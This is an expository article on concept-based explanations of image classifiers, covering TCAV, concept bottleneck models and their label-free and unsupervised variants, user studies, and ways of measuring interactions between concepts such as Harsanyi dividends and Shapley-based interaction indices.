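# Concept-based explanation of image classifiers and the discovery of unknown interactions between concepts

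## How concepts are used to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, such as a species of bird or a grade of joint disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The picture's pixel values pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, called the layer's activations. The network then produces one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. The rules that the layers follow come from training, which adjusts millions of weights until the network's answers fit a set of labelled examples. A person who reads the weights afterwards learns almost nothing. Concept-based explanation is a family of methods that describe the network's behaviour through concepts, which are properties of an image that a person can name or recognise, such as a colour, texture,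 part or object. For example, one might explain why a network classified an image as a zebra by pointing to the stripes.

Most concept-based explanations give each concept one number and add the numbers up. This works as long as a concept has the same effect whatever else is in the image, which may not be the case. For example, a network might treat a hooked beak as strong evidence for one species when the bird is brown, but as hardly any evidence when the bird is white. Two concepts interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. The harder problem in this field is finding interactions that nobody listed in advance. Work on this problem is spread across research on concept bottleneck models, attribution methods that borrow from game theory, and unsupervised concept discovery. All of it builds on a few tools for extracting concepts from a network or building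 them into one.

### From heat maps to concept vectors

People often explain a classifier's answer with a heat map, or saliency map, over the image. The simplest version computes the derivative of the logit for the class in question with respect to each pixel, and colours a pixel more strongly the more a small change there would move the logit. Other versions cover patches of the image and record how far the score drops. *CRAFT* (2023), a paper on extracting concepts from networks automatically, criticises all these maps for showing where the decisive pixels are but not what about them was decisive. If the map highlights a bird's breast, for example, the stripes, the colour or the outline may have mattered.

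Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read such maps. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then ran each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would hold up if the network had been using the picture and fall if it had been using the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps for two of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

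The same paper proposes Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts from a concept that the user picks, such as "striped". The user collects photographs of striped things, adds random photographs for contrast, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. Each photograph becomes a point in the space of that layer's activations. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector v. Thirty pictures were enough for some concepts.

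What remains is to measure what a push along that arrow does to the answer. Write a for the layer's activations on one zebra photograph, and h(a) for the zebra logit that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" on this photograph is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move a tiny way in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of all zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 85 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.85; the size of S plays no part. Since even a random heap of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random photographs, and keep a concept only if a t-test separates its scores from 0.5.

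On two widely used networks, the method gave some unsurprising results, such as that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also gave some less welcome ones, such as that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks on the category "female". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of the moderate grade also scored high for the mild grade, which is consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched the ground truth. But the fifty workers saw only heat maps, so the experiment does not show that people would have interpreted TCAV scores any better.

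TCAV is attractive because it leaves the network unchanged, but this also limits it. The user has to think of each concept in advance. The derivative describes only an infinitesimal change along the concept's direction, and *CRAFT* argues that gradients in neural networks are noisy and get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. Each score also covers only one concept, so high scores for "striped" and "four-legged" do not show whether stripes matter less on something without legs.

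### The concept bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead built the concepts into the network. Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals had already used named attributes to reach an answer, but networks that go straight from pixels to an answer later became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the design with modern networks and gave it the name that a large literature now uses.

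A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g maps an image x to a list of scores, one per concept. A score is "hard" if it can only be 0 or 1 and "soft" if it is graded. The label head f predicts the class from these scores alone, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)). To build a CBM, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a penalty for each unit whose output differs from its concept label, which records whether the concept is present in a training image. The model needs these labels only during training.

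Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to cope with g's imperfect guesses for the first time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's output, which lets f adjust to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over the training images,

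class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts weigh against the class. With λ at zero the model is an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. In between, training can bend the concept scores towards whatever helps the class, which is one way for leakage to arise, meaning that scores carry information about the class beyond the concepts whose names they bear.

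### One prediction by hand

Take a photograph of a bird, the class "cardinal", and a label head that consists of a single linear layer. The numbers are invented. The concept predictor gives the photograph 0.9 for "red wing", 0.2 for "crest" and 0.5 for "cone-shaped beak". In training, the three concepts have acquired the weights 2, 3 and 1, and a constant of −3 keeps the answer at "no" when there is little evidence. The logit is

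2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 − 3 = 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.1.

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit z into a probability, here 0.48, so the model narrowly classifies the image as "not a cardinal". The explanation lists each concept's contribution to z: 1.8 from the red wing, 0.5 from the beak, and only 0.6 of a possible 3 from the crest.

A birdwatcher looks at the photograph and notices that the bird does have a crest, flattened against its head. She replaces 0.2 with 1. The concept predictor does not run again, only the label head:

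1.8 + 3 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.3,

which is a probability of 0.91, and the answer becomes "cardinal". Replacing a predicted score with a chosen value and recomputing the prediction is an intervention. Hers added 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit. It would have added the same 2.4 for a blue bird with a flat beak, because in a linear head no concept's contribution depends on the others, a restriction that some later label heads lift. With 200 species in place of one, each species has its own row of weights, and all the rows work on the same scores.

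An intervention changes a number inside the model but does not change the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which is correlated with knee arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not give her arthritis, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the model's prediction because the score is informative.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which collects data on people at risk of knee arthritis. The model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade the severity of each X-ray from 0 to 3. The second task used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The label head was a small three-layer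 network for knees and a single linear layer for birds.

The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. All birds of a species therefore share the same concept labels in their version of CUB, even when a photograph does not show the bird's wings. In the knee data, by contrast, two patients with the same grade can have different concept labels.

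The errors below were measured on test images. The knee errors are root mean square errors, which show roughly how many grades a typical prediction is off by.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

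Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to the ordinary network. That description if anything understates their results on knees, but it is too favorable for birds, where the sequential model makes nearly 40% more mistakes than the ordinary network and only joint training comes close. The 9.3% in the bottom row comes from linear probes, classifiers that try to predict each concept from the ordinary network's activations, as a concept activation vector does. They misidentify concepts almost three times as often as the bottleneck models, and a similar gap appeared on knees. Concept-based explanations of an ordinary network therefore rely on less accurate predictions of the concepts. Koh and colleagues also object that there is no clean way to change one concept inside such a network and see how the output changes.

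To test interventions, the researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten scores were replaced, as expected, since its label head had learned from true concept labels. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true scores, because its own scores had drifted from the concepts. Koh and colleagues could not explain why interventions on knees were less effective with a linear label head than with the three-layer one, even though accuracy before intervention was about the same.

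Correcting concepts was more complicated for the bird images. A person looking at a wing reports its colour rather than answering separate questions about red, black and brown, so the oracle corrected whole groups of attributes at once. The sequential and joint label heads take raw concept logits rather than probabilities as input, so the oracle set a logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "true" and to the 5th for "false". Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the oracle had corrected several groups, which it picked in random order. The paper acknowledges that these gains are optimistic, because the oracle never errs and all birds of a species have identical labels.

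Another experiment suggests a reason to use a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their images and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against the same kind of background in training, then changed the pairings at test time. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test images. The bottleneck models did so in 48.2% to 49.6%, because a concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so it is less strongly associated with any one of them. These error rates are still high, and the researchers do not expect the advantage to hold for every set of concepts.

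### Concepts without concept labels

These methods require detailed annotations, such as 112 attributes for every bird or ten clinical readings for every knee. Much of the later work tries to avoid this requirement. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the CBM literature, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) divide these attempts into top-down and bottom-up methods. Top-down methods start with a list of named concepts and look for them in images, while bottom-up methods find recurring patterns in images or activations and then try to name them.

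Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) present the best-known top-down method in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They give the class names to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and ask for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filter the long, messy list of answers to remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name (because restating the answer explains nothing), and phrases that hardly match any training image.

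CLIP then scores how well each concept fits each training image, replacing the human annotator. This pretrained model maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space, so the dot product of a photograph's vector with that of the phrase "a yellow beak" measures how well the two match. The method next fits a linear layer on top of an existing network (the backbone) so that each unit's activations across the training images rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its concept. The measure of agreement cubes the normalised values before comparing them, which gives more weight to strongly activating images. The method discards any concept whose unit agrees too poorly with CLIP on validation images. Finally, it trains a linear label head on the ordinary class labels, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

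With 4,505 concepts on ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs, the resulting model reached 71.95% accuracy, against 76.13% for the standard network. Sparsity accounts for part of that gap, since the standard network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.35%. On CUB, the model reached 74.31% without using the dataset's own attributes, against 76.70% for the standard network. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues is "label-free" only in that it needs no concept labels. It takes the concept names from GPT-3's knowledge of the classes, the scores from CLIP, the features from a pretrained backbone and the weights from class labels. If CLIP is wrong about which birds have a cone-shaped beak, there are no human annotations to correct it.

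Bottom-up work can start from nothing more than a trained classifier. *CRAFT*, whose name stands for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, gathers the images that the network assigns to a class, wrong assignments included, since the aim is to understand the network and not the human labels. It cuts them into crops and records the activations of each crop at some layer. With n crops and p units the result is a table A of n rows and p columns, in which no entry is negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, U with n rows and r columns and W with p rows and r columns, again without negative entries, such that

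A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each of the r columns of W is a direction in activation space that serves as a candidate concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each candidate in one crop. Because no entry of U or W can be negative, a crop's activations are a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other, which tends to produce parts that people recognise. For a new image with activations a, the preprint *CRAFT* (2022) finds the concept scores u by minimising ½‖a − uWᵀ‖² while keeping every entry of u at zero or above. If a candidate seems to mix several things, the method takes the tenth of the crops that express it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

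*CRAFT* ranks concepts by their total Sobol index rather than by TCAV's derivative. To compute the index, it randomly scales the concept scores up and down, rebuilds the activations, and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounts for, alone or in combination with others. The index includes interactions of every order but combines them with the concept's solo effect, so a high value does not show whether the concept matters by itself or through interactions, or which other concepts are involved.

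The same paper tested concepts and heat maps with people. Participants studied a few images along with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of participants who got no explanation. For a network that used a biased rule to distinguish huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heat map 1.34. For leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, worse than no explanation, and no other method helped either. Heat maps did better in this test than the 52% from the caption experiment would suggest, and concepts had a large lead over them in one of the three tasks.

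CRAFT uses class labels only indirectly, through the network it explains, and it uses no language model. A person has to look at the crops to name its concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a newer bottom-up tool, and research on them has put more effort into naming concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains one on CLIP's image vectors, without labels, and treats each unit of the wide layer as a concept, so it can represent more concepts than CLIP's vectors have dimensions. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to name each unit from a large vocabulary. The named units become the bottleneck of a CBM, whose label head needs class labels for training.

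Naming the concepts is the weak point of this approach. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same naming method, calls the matching of concepts to units "non-trivial", and reports 140 valid concepts for one of its models. Some are plainly visual, such as a smile or a group of three, but others have names like "germany", which make it hard to tell what in a photograph activates the unit. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead uses a language model that accepts images to describe the pictures on which a unit scores highest. A text model then condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them for their usefulness in the classification task. This probably yields more apt names, but it adds two pretrained models whose mistakes can pass into the explanation, and it brings knowledge of the task into a process that began without it.

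### The field in 2026, and whether people decide better

The survey by Knab and colleagues covers more than 100 papers on CBMs, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images. Most use soft scores, CLIP is now a common source of features, and linear label heads are by far the most common kind. The survey's coding is a little coarse (its table lists the original CBM as linear, although its knee model was not), but there is no doubt that the typical CBM of 2026 explains a prediction by adding up weighted concept scores, as in the cardinal example. The survey also finds that user studies are scarce, and that they often test whether concept names mean something to people rather than whether people can use the explanations.

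A large study of that second question appeared in September 2026. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues report two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other they told two species of sparrow apart by concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each model used six concepts, and each participant judged ten items. By design the model was right on eight of these and wrong on two, which is close to its real test accuracy for sparrows (81.4%) and well below it for emails (92.3%). Participants worked under one of four conditions, and their average accuracy was:

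| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts, open to correction | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were better than no support, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were better than no support. They did not differ significantly from the bare answer, so this result does not show that concepts are better than the bare answer. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so the average pair of human and model did only slightly better than the model.

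The detailed results are more favourable to concepts. Seeing the model's concepts helped people catch its mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, participants who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only its answer. Participants who could change concepts were more likely to do so when the model had them wrong. They changed a sparrow concept in 33% of the cases where the model had it wrong and 5% of those where it had it right, and an email concept in 22% and 9%. For sparrows, accuracy was 88% on trials with at least one correction and 79% on trials without. For emails, corrections made no difference, perhaps because whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion.

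Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can improve on AI support without explanations, but for overall accuracy their evidence comes from a subgroup. About a third of the participants who could correct concepts never did. When these people are excluded, accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly higher than in the group shown only the AI's answer (p = 0.049). Participants who made corrections may simply be more attentive, and the answer-only group was not filtered this way. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may play a part but reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which is only some reassurance. Confidence rose only for sparrows, and only between no support and correctable concepts. Trust was slightly lower among participants who had used the corrections. In both experiments, they were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that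 the system could outperform a novice.

The sparrow task was also close to a best case. Since CUB assigns its attributes by species, the researchers had to choose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and check the annotations by hand. Both experiments used a logistic regression as the label head, so when a participant switched a concept on, the logit changed by a fixed amount regardless of the other five concepts.

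## What it means for two concepts to interact

A label head has no interactions if each concept moves the logit by a fixed amount. Measuring how far a model departs from this takes four of its outputs. Take two hard concepts, A and B, hold everything else in the model constant, and write f(a, b) for the output when A has the value a and B has the value b. Switching A on changes the output by f(1,0) − f(0,0) when B is absent and by f(1,1) − f(0,1) when B is present. The interaction is the change with B present minus the change with B absent:

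I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The formula treats A and B alike, so the same number measures how much A alters the effect of B. Epidemiologists use it for pairs of causes of disease, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, apply it to the inputs of neural networks. Here are three small models:

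| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The additive model is the invented cardinal classifier when the cone-shaped beak is absent, with "red wing" as A and "crest" as B. In the synergy model, each concept adds 1 by itself, but the two together add 5, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. Exclusive-or returns 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise, so adding A raises the output by 1 if B is absent and lowers it by 1 if B is present.

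The sign of I depends on how the annotators coded the concepts. If they had recorded "no crest" instead of "crest", every interaction with that concept would change sign while the model stayed the same.

For soft scores, the counterpart of I is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, the rate at which the slope in A changes as B grows. *H-Sets* (2026) uses such derivatives to look for interacting features in image classifiers. The average of the mixed derivative over all scores between 0 and 1 equals I. A model can therefore have an I of zero and still contain interactions, if positive interactions at some scores cancel negative ones at others.

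### Interactions come and go with the output scale

Suppose the four logits are −4, −2, −2 and 0. Then I = 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The logistic function turns these logits into probabilities of 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, for which I is about 0.28. The model is the same, but the logistic curve is steep around 0.5 and flat near 0, so an increase of 2 logits raises the probability more when the other concept has already raised the bird's logit. Nearly every linear concept bottleneck model has such interactions in its probabilities. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics text, makes the general point that a logistic model with no interaction term can still have interactions in its probabilities.

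In the synergy model, by contrast, the interaction shrinks from 3 in logits to 0.03 in probability, because a probability can barely rise further as it nears 1. The model's logits of 0, 1, 1 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.731, 0.731 and 0.993.

The scale can even change the direction of an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither tobacco smoke nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. In percentage points, the interaction is 4.5 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99, so the two exposures together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate increases. In ratios, asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 and smoking by 8.6, so with no interaction the two together would multiply it by about 52. The actual factor is 41, so the interaction is negative on this scale. They add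 that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale or the ratio scale. Saying that two concepts interact on some scale therefore means little more than saying that both have an effect.

Genetics shows more clearly than research on concepts how often an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores for traits such as height. Of these, 46% lost significance on some power-transformed scale, and 23% did so on a log scale. The interaction for height was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not on the log scale (p = 0.09), as one would expect if genes change height by a percentage.

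Exclusive-or is an exception, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs leaves A's effect positive without B and negative with B. The difference between the two effects can therefore never be zero. Costantino and colleagues call such interactions scale-independent. The interaction in the synergy model does depend on the scale, since a rescaling that changed 5 to 2 would make the model additive.

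Work on image classifiers mostly uses either the raw logit or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). These are the same for a single yes-or-no output but can differ when there are more classes. Suppose a classifier has three classes. The logit for "crow" is always 0, and the logits for "cardinal" and "jay" start at 0. Concept A adds 4 to the logit for "cardinal", and concept B adds 4 to the logit for "jay". No logit contains an interaction, but the log-odds of "crow" contain an interaction of 2.65, because once A has made "cardinal" likely, there is less probability left for B to take away from "crow". Logits are better for testing whether an additive label head could replace a model, and probabilities are better for predicting how a correction will change the confidence that a user sees.

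### Sets of three or more

When a model includes a third concept C, the value of I for A and B can depend on C. Suppose a rule assigns an image to a class if at least two of the three field marks A, B and C are present. If C is absent, A and B are both necessary, and I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If C is present, either A or B suffices, and I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Summarizing the pair with a single number would mean choosing one of these values or averaging them, which would hide the dependence on C.

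The Harsanyi dividend, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi's work on cooperative games, avoids this by starting from an empty image and crediting each set only with what its smaller subsets leave over. Write v(S) for the output when the concepts in S are present and all others are absent. The dividend of S is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. For a pair, this is the familiar I with everything else absent. For three concepts it is

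d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅).

In the two-of-three rule, each concept alone has a dividend of 0 and each pair has a dividend of 1. The pairs' dividends add up to 3, but the output with all three marks is 1, so the triple has a dividend of −2.

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove that the sum of the dividends inside any set, plus the model's output for an empty input, exactly equals its output for that set. This equality, which they present as a guarantee of faithfulness, holds for any function, because n concepts have 2ⁿ subsets and the dividends only re-encode 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ other numbers. Ten knee concepts yield 1,024 dividends, and the 112 bird attributes yield about 5 × 10³³. The decomposition is useful only if most dividends are close to zero, which researchers have to establish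 by measuring them on real networks.

### How one number per concept hides an interaction

The Shapley value is the most common way to reduce the 2ⁿ numbers to n, one per concept. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. A concept's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that concept is added, averaged over all orders in which the concepts can be added one at a time. Equivalently, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the concepts in its set.

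For exclusive-or and an image that contains both concepts, adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. A's average contribution is therefore zero, and so is B's. In terms of dividends, each concept gets its own 1 plus half of the pair's −2. An explanation that listed these values would suggest that the model uses neither concept, although removing either one changes the answer.

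Less extreme cases are harder to notice. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each input has a value of 1 and an average of 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, but setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by only 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, treat such results as a fundamental flaw. One of their examples, restated in terms of birds, is a rule under which a brown bird belongs to the class if its beak is hooked, and any other bird belongs if it has a crest. For a brown bird with a hooked beak and a crest, averaging over all combinations of the features not held fixed gives Shapley values of 3/8 for the beak, 1/8 for the crest and exactly 0 for the colour, even though the colour determines which of the other two features counts. Huang and Marques-Silva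 call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the answer. The colour is relevant in this sense, because "brown" and "hooked beak" together guarantee the answer but neither does alone.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to divide a total fairly, not to describe a rule, and *Shapley Sets* concedes that its equal values make sense as shares of the change in the prediction. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but people who read concept explanations usually want to know what the model would do if a concept were different. A method can also take interactions into account without revealing them. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticises earlier concept-based methods for treating each concept as an independent unit, and proposes a Shapley value computed over neighbouring concepts. The resulting scores reflect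 the interactions, but a reader who sees one score per concept cannot tell which concepts interacted.

### Three scores for a pair

Interaction indices assign each pair of concepts its own number. They differ in how they treat effects that need three or more concepts, since an explanation that stops at pairs has no separate term for those effects. Suppose a logit is the number of concepts present, out of three, plus a bonus of 6 if all three are present. The dividends are 1 for each concept, 0 for each pair and 6 for the triple, so the logit for the full image is 9.

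| Index | Each concept | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The Shapley interaction index treats A and B as a single unit, places that unit and the remaining concepts in a random order, and computes I with the concepts that come before the pair already present. C comes before the pair in half of the orders, so the pair gets half of 6, or 3. Single concepts keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to 9, and the pair values are added to that total. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this double counting. Their own index, Shapley-Taylor, orders A and B separately and computes I with only the concepts that precede both already present. C precedes both in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 2. A single concept gets its effect on an otherwise empty image.

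*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the scores whose sum within each subset of concepts best predicts the model's output for that subset. The prediction must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and the scores minimise a weighted squared error over the other subsets. In the example, Faith-Shap predicts 0 for one concept, where the model's output is 1, and 3 for two concepts, where the output is 2. Shapley-Taylor is correct for single concepts but predicts 4 for two, and its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap.

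Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider repairing the Shapley interaction index by subtracting the pairs' shares from the single concepts. They reject the result because a large bonus c can make a concept's own effect negative when it should be 1. They give that effect as 1 − c/3, but their formula yields 1 − c/6, which is 0 here, the same value Faith-Shap assigns. The dispute is therefore partly about the purpose of a main effect. In Shapley-Taylor, it describes what a concept does alone, while in Faith-Shap it is whatever value makes the whole approximation most accurate.

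Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their method, Faith-Shap. In a team of 11, any group of two or more earns one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, and a person working alone earns nothing. One would expect a negative interaction between members. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because a lone worker earns nothing, and then has to divide the team's earnings among the pairs, which gives each pair +0.1.

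Shapley-Taylor does better on the two-of-three rule, assigning 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single concepts. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair in such a majority rule, because the values of 1 and −1 cancel. Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero, and it gives each concept 1/3, so a rule made up entirely of interactions appears additive. A search that ranks pairs by one of these indices can therefore miss an interaction that another index would rank first. Extending the explanation to triples would solve the problem here, but would leave more numbers to read.

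### What "absent" means

All of these quantities require the model's output with some concepts absent. In a bottleneck with hard scores, an absent concept gets a score of 0. With soft scores, the right value is less obvious, because the label head may never have received a score of exactly 0 in training. One option is the 5th-percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used for "false". If the inputs are regions of an image, the removed regions have to be filled with something. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) notes that researchers conventionally use zeros or the average pixel value, and that the choice affects both Shapley values and interactions.

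*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to define a concept's absence. The first replaces the missing concepts with a fixed reference, such as 0. The second averages the output over values drawn from the data without regard to the concepts that are present, which they call the marginal value. The third averages only over cases that match the concepts that are present, which gives the conditional value.

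These definitions can change the result. In exclusive-or with both concepts present, a reference of 0 gave I = −2 and Shapley values of zero. If each concept is present in half of all images, independently of the other, using the marginal value instead gives an output of 0.5 when at least one concept is missing and 0 when neither is. I is then −0.5 and each Shapley value is −0.25, so the earlier Shapley values of zero depended on the reference as well as the rule. A fixed reference also leaves out any concept that already has the reference value. If absence means "no crest", the crest cannot appear in any interaction for an image of a bird without one, even if the lack of a crest decided the classification.

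Conditional values can also mislead, because correlation between concepts can produce a nonzero interaction in a model that only adds their contributions. Suppose a linear head adds 1 for a black wing and 1 for a black tail, and that every bird in the data has both or neither, in equal numbers. For a bird with both, the average output is 1 if neither concept is given. If either one is given, the other is certain and the output is 2, the same as with both. The interaction is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. Marginal values give 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0, but computing them requires black-winged birds with pale tails, which do not exist in the data.

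The dividends reproduce the outputs exactly under every baseline, so accuracy cannot be used to choose between baselines. Ren and colleagues (2021) call the choice of optimal baseline values an open problem. They adjust the values, within a small range around the average, so that fewer dividends are large. This makes explanations shorter, but part of that brevity comes from the procedure and cannot count as evidence about the network.

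### Dependence, hierarchy and causation

The black-winged birds illustrate dependence, which means that two concepts occur together more or less often than chance would predict. Dependence is a property of the data, and a linear head can add up dependent concepts without any interaction between them. Independent concepts can also interact. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) considers exclusive-or with two independent coin flips as inputs. The two flips together determine the output, but one flip alone doesn't help predict the other flip or the output, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

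Hierarchy is a relation between the meanings of concepts. A beak is part of a head, so any bird with a visible beak has a visible head. A label head may still give each concept a weight and add the two, so the concepts need not interact. The formula for I gives a value for this pair, but computing it requires the output for a bird with a beak and no head, which no photograph could show. Colour and beak shape can interact even though neither is part of the other.

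Interaction can be confused with hierarchy because some researchers use interactions to define wholes. *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks* (2021) treats the contribution of a dog's head as what remains when the effects of each part and each pair are subtracted from the joint effect of all three parts: eye, nose and ear. A large remainder is evidence that the network responds to the combination. But if a network only added up evidence from the three parts, there would be no remainder, even though the parts would still form a head.

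Interaction between two concepts in a model is different from causation between them. Rain makes streets wet, but a classifier of weather photographs might give "raindrops" and "wet street" a fixed weight each, so the two do not interact. Wing colour does not cause beak shape, but a model may still use one only when the other is present. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, cautions that an interaction need not have a meaningful causal interpretation. Setting the concept scores in a label head and recomputing the output can establish what causes that output, but not how raindrops and streets affect each other.

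### What is unknown, and which labels are missing

Researchers may call interactions "unknown" when people have named all the concepts but nobody has listed which ones interact. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an example using three-dimensional scans of motorbikes that annotators had already divided into named parts. They calculated Harsanyi dividends and found that the light and the front wheel usually had a positive joint effect on the network's output, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually had a negative one.

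An interaction is harder to interpret when one of the concepts has no name, for example because it is a direction in activation space that *CRAFT* extracted. Someone then has to work out what that concept represents before the interaction can explain anything, and a wrong name produces a wrong explanation even if the interaction was measured correctly.

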